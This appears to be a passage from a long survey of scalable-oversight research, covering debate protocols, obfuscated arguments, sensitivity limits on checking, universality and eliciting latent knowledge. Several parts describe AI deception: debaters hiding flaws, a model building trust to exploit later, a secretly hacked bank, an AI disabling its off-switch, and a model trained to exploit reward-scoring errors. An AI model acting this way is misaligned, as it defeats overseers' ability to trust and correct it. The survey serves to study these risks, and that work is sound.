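Another reader used Hubinger's results to argue against the proposals. No physical machine can solve large instances of problems outside P. A perfectly trained model under HCH or debate would solve such problems, so nobody can build one. The arguments that these schemes are safe are about perfectly trained models, so they don't show that any model people could build would be safe.

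The second step depends on the conjecture that PSPACE is larger than P when the argument is applied to debate, but it follows from a theorem when applied to weak HCH, which reaches EXP. The stronger result about HCH's power therefore also strengthens this argument against relying on HCH.

Shah objected to the first step because P, in the analogy, stands for whatever a human can solve. The step therefore implies that nobody can build a machine that solves problems a human can't, which is much less plausible than the literal claim about P. He accepted that real models won't be optimal, but still thought it useful to know what an optimal one would do. He trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would find the best policy given unlimited data and computation, although no real system has either.

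That comparison is reassuring if a nearly perfect model behaves almost as well as a perfect one, but this may not hold for the Turing machine. In the example with two ones, there are 20 possible questions about the machine's state and its three cells at the five times. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer, that the machine is in state Even at time 1 when it should be Odd, and every other answer follows correctly from the answers it depends on. The person working out cell 2 at time 2 then applies the wrong rule and reports an O. At time 4 the machine reads that O, and the model's final answer is "No".

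This model agrees with the assisted human on 19 of 20 questions but gets the one that matters wrong. In a run of 2^40 steps, the training objective might count only one mismatch among a trillion trillion questions, even though everything after the mistake was wrong. Random errors are nearly as damaging. If each step independently had a one-in-a-trillion chance of corrupting the machine's state, about two-thirds of runs would go wrong.

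Irving and colleagues acknowledged the same gap for debate, writing that no practical system can achieve optimal play. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not meaning to mislead, though they called this far from a solid argument. Debate gives someone a reason to find the mistake at time 1. However, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that the original theory assumes an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps, and a dishonest one may be able to hide the mistake in an argument too long for anyone to search.

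Hubinger agreed that arguments about perfectly trained models don't automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily counted against the proposals, but it meant researchers would have to find guarantees that still hold when training is imperfect.

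## Which divisions of a problem can be checked when models are imperfect

A perfect debater always knows which part of a false answer is false. In the dispute over how many primes there are up to 20, the honest debater could count the primes in each half, so it always challenged the half with the wrong count. Real models will sometimes know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. The proofs about optimal play don't cover that case, and since 2020 researchers have been working out which divisions of a problem someone can still check when a debater can't locate the mistake.

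### A false argument whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The team had found remedies for several kinds of cheating, such as evasive answers and repeating the same question forever, but had none for the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into so many plausible steps that even an expert who knows it is wrong cannot find the flaw.

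Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the numbers up to the square root into two halves and makes a separate claim for each half, that it contains no prime factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. It takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, and an honest debater who guesses each time will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

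The judge can't reject an argument just because an opponent says it has a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics questions worried them more. In those, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The flaw is in the claim if the claim is false, and in the step from the claim to the answer if the claim is true. The debater doesn't need to know which, and repeats the procedure until the argument is large. As far as the team could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs,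 a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Sound arguments looked much the same. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. In one, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be right. If each of 30 steps independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which was probably too much to expect.

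Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust debate only for problems in MA, not for all of PSPACE as had seemed possible. MA is the class of problems whose answers have a written proof short enough for a fast checker to verify using some random choices. They thought this limit would matter in practice because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable amount of time. The experts' confidence comes from experience with many similar cases.

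### The same failure without a dishonest debater

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also be an important limit on iterated amplification. On AXRP, Barnes described the two methods as parallel.

An amplified team has no dishonest member, but it can divide a question into parts that its helpers can't answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether a number like RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and asks a helper about each. No helper can search a range that large, so each gives the most likely answer, that its range contains no factor. Only one of the million answers is wrong, but the person combines them and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

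The model behind these helpers would look almost perfect in training. The person at the top sees a million consistent replies, just as they would if the number were prime, and has no opponent to point out the mistake. Someone could find it by working through the whole tree, but the model is trained to make that unnecessary.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, avoids obfuscation by dropping the step-by-step narrowing. One model writes out its entire argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater does work proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because it can check every written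 step. A dishonest debater can no longer rely on a search through all the possible factors of RSA-2048, because nobody could write that search out.

Human judgements vary, so the protocol also handles probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. One model leaves out a study on the grounds that a person would have a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in its methods. If the other model objects, human raters read the study. The first model wins if the share of raters who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

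Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements is proportional to K², so it is constant if K is fixed. But with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to compare the raters' verdict with the claimed probability to within 0.17 percentage points.

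The protocol's main drawback is that it requires a complete written argument, with every step simple enough for a person to judge. For a large change to a computer program, the model would have to document how and why each piece works. A model can't use the protocol for a correct answer it learned from experience if it has no written argument of feasible length.

### Asking only for probabilities

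In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) again narrow the debate to one subclaim at a time. They first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. A prover model divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator model gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate moves there. The prover is rewarded only if it named the right direction, in proportion to the estimator's error. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

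Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, and then the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains very little by hiding it. The estimator is like a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

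An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In an unstable argument, the estimator can assign each step a slightly lower probability and reject a true conclusion with little penalty. False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore treats stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety. Without stability, the protocol returns no answer, and if that happens on a large share of the relevant questions, the protocol isn't very useful.

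The guarantee is weaker than the one for complete written arguments. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any single question wrong, and it requires an estimator suited to the particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs not much more computation than the prover. But their construction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry it out, and developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. Their limit on the estimator's computation also includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This is about a billion when q is 10, so each division must have only a few parts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists other open problems, including that the estimator can no longer offer counterarguments and that an honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately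 to know which subclaim to pick.

### Ninety-nine papers

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works for the same class of problems, but its guarantee covers every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Suppose a prover says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The prover says that 66 of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A checker with no information about which claims are false can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and find a false one at least 17 times in 66, or about one time in four.

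If the prover says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim is enough to change the verdict, and a random check may find that claim only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets the checker object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the prover loses, so an honest prover has to find a less sensitive argument.

The measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, such that every set of errors that would flip the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to flip the verdict, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is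 50. If errors have flipped the verdict, a checker that picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight will find a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

Each paper's findings may depend on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. The checker follows one path down and asks a person about the claim at the end, so its chance of finding a lie falls by a factor of ρ at each level.

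| What the prover says at each level | Fewest errors that flip the verdict | Sensitivity | Search cost at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | About 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 50³ = 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 99³ = 970,299 |

The search figures show how the work grows, but a checker needs several times as many runs to be confident. With 66 of 99 at each level, one run has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 290 runs, still a tiny part of the tree, catch it 99% of the time.

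The last row describes a mathematical proof, in which one wrong step ruins the result, so checking steps at random saves no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. The tree that runs a Turing machine one question at a time is just as fragile. Each answer in it depends on two others, so a checker tracing a mistake down the tree may have only an even chance of choosing the right branch at each level. Its chance of still following the mistake after 40 levels would then be about one in a trillion, and the tree in Hubinger's example has more than a trillion levels.

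People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose a reviewer never passes a bad paper, wrongly fails 1% of good ones, and rejects the whole claim after one failure. With 66 of 99 papers, 16 random checks are enough to pass a false claim less than 1% of the time, and a true claim passes 85% of the time. With 50 of 99, the reviewer has to check all 50 papers to keep the rate for false claims below 1%, and a true claim passes only 61% of the time.

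### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If the best division of a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, a checker needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d. For example, when ρ^d is 64, it needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest helper. The count includes both the judgements people make and those the helper predicts.

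The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgement is a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. Much stronger methods might be available if the checker could see how those answers were reached. For example, the classic proof for a single untrusted machine turns the judge's reasoning into arithmetic, so that true and false become 1 and 0, and "x and y" becomes x × y. The judge then asks what the formula equals when x is a random number, such as 17, and almost always catches a machine that has lied. This doesn't work with black-box human judgement, because a person can say whether a study is flawed but can't say what their answer would be if "flawed" had the value 17.

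In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true whatever black box the parties can consult. The classic proof doesn't relativise, but debate's power to decide everything in PSPACE does, because two debaters can narrow their disagreement to one question for the box without knowing how it works. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute hold that such a result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Otherwise, it may depend on a mathematical description of human judgement that nobody has. Li and colleagues think that getting past their limit requires partly relaxing the black-box assumption, but they doubt that anyone can read the code of human judgement.

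### Checking one model without a rival

All the debate protocols assume that a capable model will argue the honest side. This is a strong assumption when nobody knows whether any available model is honest. It also fits amplification poorly, because in amplification a team audits one model rather than judging between two.

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, proposes a method that uses one debater instead of two. A theorem shows that no method of this kind works for every computation. If a result depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, for example, the judge has to check all million. The method therefore requires the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if up to some fraction ε of the judgements change. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider this requirement natural because human judgements contain errors anyway, and people can often add robustness by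 rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote.

The model lists the human judgements that its answer uses and proves that the answer follows from them. The proof involves no human judgement, so the older algebraic methods work on it. The judge then checks a random sample of the list. If the answer is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed judgements must also be wrong. This condition, called robustness, is a special case of low sensitivity. With ε at 1%, 100 checks find an error at least 63% of the time, and 459 find one 99% of the time. A single check chosen uniformly from all 99 papers would find one of the 17 false claims about one time in six. The weighted method ignores the 33 papers the prover doesn't rely on, so a single check finds a false claim about one time in four.

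A dishonest model could change its list after seeing which entries the judge wants to check, especially when some judgements depend on earlier ones. Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this by making the model commit to its list in advance, which complicates the protocol and adds to the judge's work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on developers' ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The judge asks about one entry, restores the model to its state before the question, and asks about another. The model has no record of the judge's other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

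The method also avoids cryptography, which many practical proof systems rely on. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions that AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. In a small experiment, their black box was a program that identifies handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The judge consulted it about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times, with at most about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. So few checks can give that much confidence only if a wrong result requires roughly 30% of the answers to be wrong, so the tested computations must have been very robust to errors. The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't restore, such as a file on another computer.

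### A ceiling on checking

These results limit what someone can verify with little work, not what a group can work out. If everyone in the tree of 970,299 claims answers correctly, the person at the top gets the right answer whether 66 papers agree or only 50. Sensitivity matters to someone who can't repeat the work and wants to know whether to believe the result. Weak HCH can therefore be as powerful as Hubinger proved, even though most of what it could compute couldn't be checked this way.

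In iterated amplification, the limit on checking could also limit capability. Developers can't run the full tree, and Christiano wants the amplified team to audit each new model. If the best argument for an answer is too sensitive to errors, the team can't tell whether the model's answer is based on knowledge or a good guess. The team can either reject such answers, which loses some of the model's ability, or accept them, which loses the assurance that audits were meant to provide.

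The theory also assumes much of what Yudkowsky and Wentworth dispute. Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that it starts from a computation that would give a safe answer if people ran it in full, but that is too large to run. Someone must already have found such a computation, and most of its human judgements must be right. Irving names systematic human error as a weak point. Robustness protects against a few wrong judgements, but if people share a bias that makes them misjudge 17 of the 66 papers, the checks will confirm the wrong answer.

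A problem can be hard to divide but easy to check, or the reverse. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation may require an idea that no worker can absorb in one day, yet a test run would show whether the method works. The choice between two transit systems divides easily into thirteen tasks, but if the answer depends on one uncertain forecast of passenger numbers, these protocols have no easy way to confirm it.

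## Whether a group of people can understand everything a computation knows

The debate protocols end with a person judging one small claim. In iterated amplification, the overseers also have to judge the model that produced the answer. If the model has learned something they have missed, it may be able to use that against them.

Suppose developers train a model to write original stories, and a team of people with AI helpers rewards the best ones. The model copies a chapter from an obscure book in its training data. The team is smarter than the model in almost every way, but it rewards the copied chapter because nobody on the team has read the book. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. A strong agent B watches a weaker agent A. When A takes an action y, it receives the reward B(y). B wants A to maximise some quantity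 U, so B(y) should be B's estimate of U(y). This works only if A can't predict where the estimate will be wrong, and B's greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that.

Christiano's proposed solution is universality. An overseer is universal if it understands everything useful that a computation of comparable size knows. A universal overseer would know about the book because the model does. Suppose the model chooses one action over another because the first earns a higher reward, and the reward is the overseer's honest estimate of how good the action is. Anyone who trusts that estimate over both the model's and their own has to agree that the model chose well. Christiano wrote in 2019 that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal.

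### Christiano's 2019 definition

The definition in *Towards formalizing universality* starts with what it means for a program to believe something. The overseer's beliefs are whatever it says when someone asks. Other computations may lie or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to them. For example, we could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or if a program outputs 1 when given 101, and would have output 0 if 101 had been composite, we could conclude that it knows 101 is prime.

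A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say it knows the theorem.

Christiano admits that this is the least formal part. One reader objected that nobody can work out an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone, so the interpreter ends up choosing them. Christiano avoids picking an interpretation by requiring the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs ascribed by any reasonable method. Arbitrary interpretations don't make the overseer's task harder, because only real work by the computation makes its beliefs accurate.

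The next step is to define "better informed". It can't mean being closer to the truth on every question. Someone who learns that a die shows an even number is better informed than before, but if the die shows a 2, they have also become more confident that it shows a 6. So Christiano compares the two sets of beliefs from a third point of view, ours. Write E[X] for our best estimate of a quantity X, E1[X] for the overseer's estimate, and E2[X] for the estimate ascribed to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if

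E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple enough fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is our estimate of X once we have learned Φ. The right side is what we then expect the overseer's estimate to be. In other words, whatever we find out about what the two of them believe, we still side with the overseer.

For example, suppose we learn that the overseer expects a new transit line to carry 40,000 passengers a day and the model predicts 60,000. If the overseer dominates the model, we should expect 40,000. If we would settle on 45,000 instead, we must think the model's prediction may reflect information the overseer has missed.

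No single overseer could dominate every computation, because a more sophisticated computation is always possible. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C. A[C]'s resources depend on C, and he wants it to be only slightly more powerful than C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity. In the practical version, A[C] can also inspect C, including its training data and internal workings if C is a neural network. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

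### What the definition leaves open

The definition is based on our trust, so its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a model designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the overseer is universal, we expect it to know about any backdoor that will work. Christiano concedes that this isn't as good as knowing the model will fail, but he thinks it removes the reason to expect a disaster. Shah points out that an overseer with convincing but invalid arguments could also meet the condition, because we would trust it.

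The definition also requires too much. One reader imagined that X is a random number we have just thought of. No overseer can estimate X as well as we can, so the equation fails even though the number has nothing to do with safety. Christiano agreed that a better definition would relax this requirement.

Hubinger found a gap that matters more for training. In *nuances with ascription universality* (2019), he imagines a system that deceives its programmers. It fails a test of honesty based on the same idea, because its internal reasoning contains beliefs that it doesn't report. A lookup table listing what the system would have said in every situation would take the same deceptive actions without reasoning, so an inspector who looked only inside the table would find nothing hidden. Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something similar, with the training process supplying the unsafe entries.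 The definition can be extended to cover whatever system built the table, but then even a perfect tool for reading a finished network might not be enough, because developers would also have to understand the process that trained it.

### A program found by search

In Christiano's main test case, a computer searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels on a set of images well, then runs it on a new image. Nobody wrote the program or supplied a reason why it should work, but its record gives us grounds to trust it. So if the program uses a certain curve as evidence of a dog, the overseer has to understand what that implies about the new image rather than dismiss the program as a black box.

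How hard this is depends on what program the search finds. If the program makes a few logical deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", the group can follow the deductions, see that the axioms explain the data, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. If it simulates a room atom by atom, the group also has to work out which atoms make up Alice and infer facts about her from how they move.

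The third kind of program reasons in a way that people don't. Christiano imagines one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a proposition, and each entry is the chance that two propositions are both true. The entries have to obey certain rules, such as that if propositions i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. Among the tables that obey these rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, and reads its forecast from the top left corner.

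The group can easily learn that the forecasts are good. The other entries may also hold true information about the world, but the rows have no labels. To use them, the group would have to search for a "bridging hypothesis", a guess about which row stands for which proposition, and prefer the one that best explains both the rules and the program's success. Christiano hopes that this search isn't much harder than the one that found the program. He calls the discussion speculative, and worries more about programs that work without anyone understanding why than about AI systems that design new AI systems, where the group can learn why the designer trusts its design.

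### Ramanujan's insights

Alex Zhu illustrated the problem with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for answers that seemed to come to him in sudden flashes. If HCH is universal, it has to know everything known by an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as Ramanujan did. Zhu could see how people who break their reasoning into explicit verbal steps might verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have verified most of them, but not why such people should be able to reproduce the intuitions that led to those results.

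One reader replied that the flashes are largely a legend. In a well-known story, a friend asked Ramanujan to find a house on a street where the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction. If the street has n houses and the house is number m, the condition is

m² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying both sides by 8 and rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2m)² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288 houses. The reader thought an experienced mathematician could spot the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan had spent years on continued fractions.

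The story about the number 1729 is similar. When G. H. Hardy called it dull, Ramanujan answered that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had recorded this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

This makes Ramanujan a poor example, but Zhu's doubt doesn't depend on him. A trained network can recognise a pattern without leaving a record of the steps for anyone to look up. And even if Ramanujan took many small steps, he relied on years of practice, which a worker with one day doesn't have.

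Christiano replied that universality doesn't require the group to produce the intuition. A universal reasoner may use an intuition because it works. The group can check past theorems, conclude that a process P outputs true statements, and trust P on the next one. The group has to do more only if P's intuitions also reflect facts that nobody can check against the record. In the worst case, P outputs true statements to gain trust that it plans to exploit, and the group has to know about the plan.

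Dai still objected that P's record fits "P outputs true statements" and "P outputs true statements in the cases I can check" equally well. The second hypothesis might therefore keep a probability of almost 50%, which is far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and said that the second hypothesis is catastrophic only if P is working against its users. But a P that was waiting to deceive its users would have the same record, so a group has to look inside P to rule that out.

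### The price of understanding

Dai's other objection is about how much computation HCH would need. He guessed that HCH would have to work out how and why the theorem prover succeeds, then reason in the same way. Christiano assumes that if a computation fits within a budget N, HCH can dominate it with a budget of kN, where k is a constant. Dai saw no reason for k to stay constant. To understand a tangled algorithm, people may need a new theory, and the work required to find one could grow much faster than the computation required to run the algorithm.

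The size of k matters when HCH checks its own work, which is one of Christiano's main uses of universality. One part of the group looks for the best argument that a record of HCH's reasoning contains something harmful, and another decides whether the argument is right. They do this three times and take a majority vote. Suppose a computation of budget N goes bad with probability ε, and a check that uses k times as much computation goes bad with probability kε. If the checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three go bad is about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million, that chance is three in ten billion when k is 10, but three in a million when k is 1,000, which is worse than having no check.

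Dai further concluded that if the overseers understand everything the network is doing at each stage of gradient descent, they are in effect programming it by hand in small steps. Ordinary programming would be faster, and even that can't compete with machine learning, or people wouldn't use machine learning.

Christiano thinks this overstates what overseers have to understand. They need to know which facts the model knows, but they don't need to understand everything it does. His example is linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data. It probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, yet running it is far easier than choosing the line by hand. This answers Dai for simple models. Christiano and Dai disagree about whether it holds for a network that plans and proves theorems.

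### Questions too small to be dangerous

So far the people in the group have been free to read whatever they like, which Christiano doesn't think is safe. He defines an "attack" as any series of messages that makes a helper stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. A majority vote among copies of the helper doesn't help, because they will probably all fall for the same attack. His plan, called security amplification, aims to make the group harder to attack than any of its members by splitting dangerous inputs into harmless pieces.

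The method for this is meta-execution. A worker sees a short text with pointers to further messages and decides what to do next without reading the whole input. Meta-execution works if the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs.

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it at random. One way to come up with a question is to think of a bigger one and take a part of it. "When did this happen?" is part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, and of asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A part that belongs to many bigger questions is easy to come up with, so it counts as simple. If people use this method half the time, and each question has 16 parts, then a part is simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1 in 32, which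 means the part has to leave out about five bits of information.

He then asked how many random questions a careful person could face before one turned out to be an attack. Ten people who each invent a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year of full working weeks, and he thought a dedicated team could test 100 million. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 questions without an attack and unsafe with 10^30. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders converted these figures into the amount a worker could read at a time:

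| Kind of input | With 10^8 possible inputs | With 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Saunders calls such a worker a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as they can in 15 minutes or a day, which is how most people picture the humans in HCH. He points out that someone who can receive only a finite set of inputs could write down an answer to each in advance, and a lookup table of those answers could then replace them. So anyone who doubts that consulting a fixed table a great many times could accomplish some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

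### What the small pieces leave out

Dai gave the example of a translator who has learned French from thousands of sentences. The translator may be able to access that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If each worker sees two or three words, the group loses most of what the translator knows.

Christiano accepts the loss and would keep dividing the task, even if the group eventually forgets its French and can only recommend a dictionary. He cares about whether the remaining abilities are enough for a large group to become arbitrarily capable. If they are, the group could relearn French from books or translators, and weigh the risks of doing so.

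In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extends the translator example to corrigibility, the property Christiano most wants to preserve. A person's sense of how to help someone and leave them in control may be like the translator's French, in that they use it when they read a whole request and picture the person who made it. Workers who see only fragments will take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it. If they are sent to learn about people from outside sources, the dilemma returns, because large pieces of information may corrupt them and small ones won't tell them what they need to know.

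Dai imagines a user who asks an AI to make some money and finds that it has secretly hacked a bank, not knowing the user would object. Christiano classes this as incompetence, which his method isn't meant to rule out, though he thinks this mistake would be easy to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the theft because it knew the user would stop it. Dai had used "corrigibility" more broadly, and later added a note saying so.

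The distinction reduces what has to be handled within the small pieces, but doesn't eliminate it. A group can divide "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What would best achieve that?" This division can cause harm even though both questions sound harmless, because the best way to satisfy a rough guess at the user's wishes may include stopping the user from correcting the guess. Christiano would instead have workers ask what they should do given their best guess about the user's values. He doesn't know exactly how workers should behave to avoid such mistakes, but says they will need to understand the theory of what goes wrong, so good sense alone won't be enough.

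Zhu worried instead about knowledge that people can't put into words. He described helping an awkward friend who read clever replies aloud from slips of paper on dates. Zhu found it easy to explain why his friend should stop, but hard to convey what was wrong with it in a way that would prevent similar mistakes. Christiano agreed that people have a lot of this knowledge, but didn't think an AI needs to share it to be safe. He thinks innocent mistakes that end in catastrophe are rare, while Zhu thinks they are common.

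Christiano's best evidence that small pieces can add up to perception is a game he had played three times, in which two debaters argue about what is in an image that the judge can't see. One debater says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then says that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But three games are thin evidence, and the debaters could see the whole image, whereas in HCH someone would have to find the ears starting from the pixels.

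Dai also asked why anyone would use people at all, since workers who interpret requests from two-word fragments would be little more than Wentworth's transistors. Christiano answered much as he had answered Yudkowsky, that amplification could make a very slow method usable. He added that even a person limited to small inputs is more flexible than hand-written code. He estimated that if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that its core will be an explicit method that researchers understand. Otherwise, the core would be a messier method supplied by people's habits.

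After working through this, Saunders became more nervous about the approach. He had thought of it as an AI that learns to reason from people, but with low bandwidth, people first have to figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that.

The dilemma is also a problem for the definition of universality. If restricting the workers removes some of their knowledge, the group no longer knows everything we know, so it can't be universal from our point of view. Christiano suggests judging the group from the point of view of someone who also lacks that knowledge. He compares this to being told that you would expect an AI to do well if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy to hear that, although the AI might still cause an accident that any chemist would have foreseen. The reader he was answering saw no reason to trust the less informed view. Christiano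 expected to replace the definition before anyone had to rely on it.

### Getting the model to report what it knows

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu addressed the same gap in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations represent the theft, but the people watching the screen see a diamond. They call this latent knowledge and ask how to train a "reporter" that answers questions about it truthfully.

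Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that puts the AI's internal information into words does as well on those cases as one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when that person would be wrong, which is when developers need the reporter.

One response is to use AI to inform the people until they understand everything the AI understands. This is universality again, and the report rejects it as a general solution for much the same reason as Dai. Gradient descent may find a way to predict the world with fewer resources than any group of researchers would need to understand it. The report therefore looks for a method that would work even when the overseers can't rediscover what the model has learned.

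In the off-switch game, an AI that shares a person's goals can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never loses by waiting. But researchers have since proved that if each can see things the other can't, the AI may do better by disabling the switch, even though both want the same outcome. An overseer's good judgement is therefore not enough to make deference the best policy, but a universal overseer would be.

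Experiments have made more progress on the narrower task of finding one thing hidden in a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's training data and internal workings as well as its answers. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The result supports Christiano's practical version of universality, in which the overseer can inspect the computation. But the researchers had planted an objective that could be stated in a sentence, and the teams knew they were looking for something. A universal overseer would also have to find facts that nobody planted and that may have no name, such as those in the unlabelled rows of the stock-market program.

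## What experiments with divided work have found

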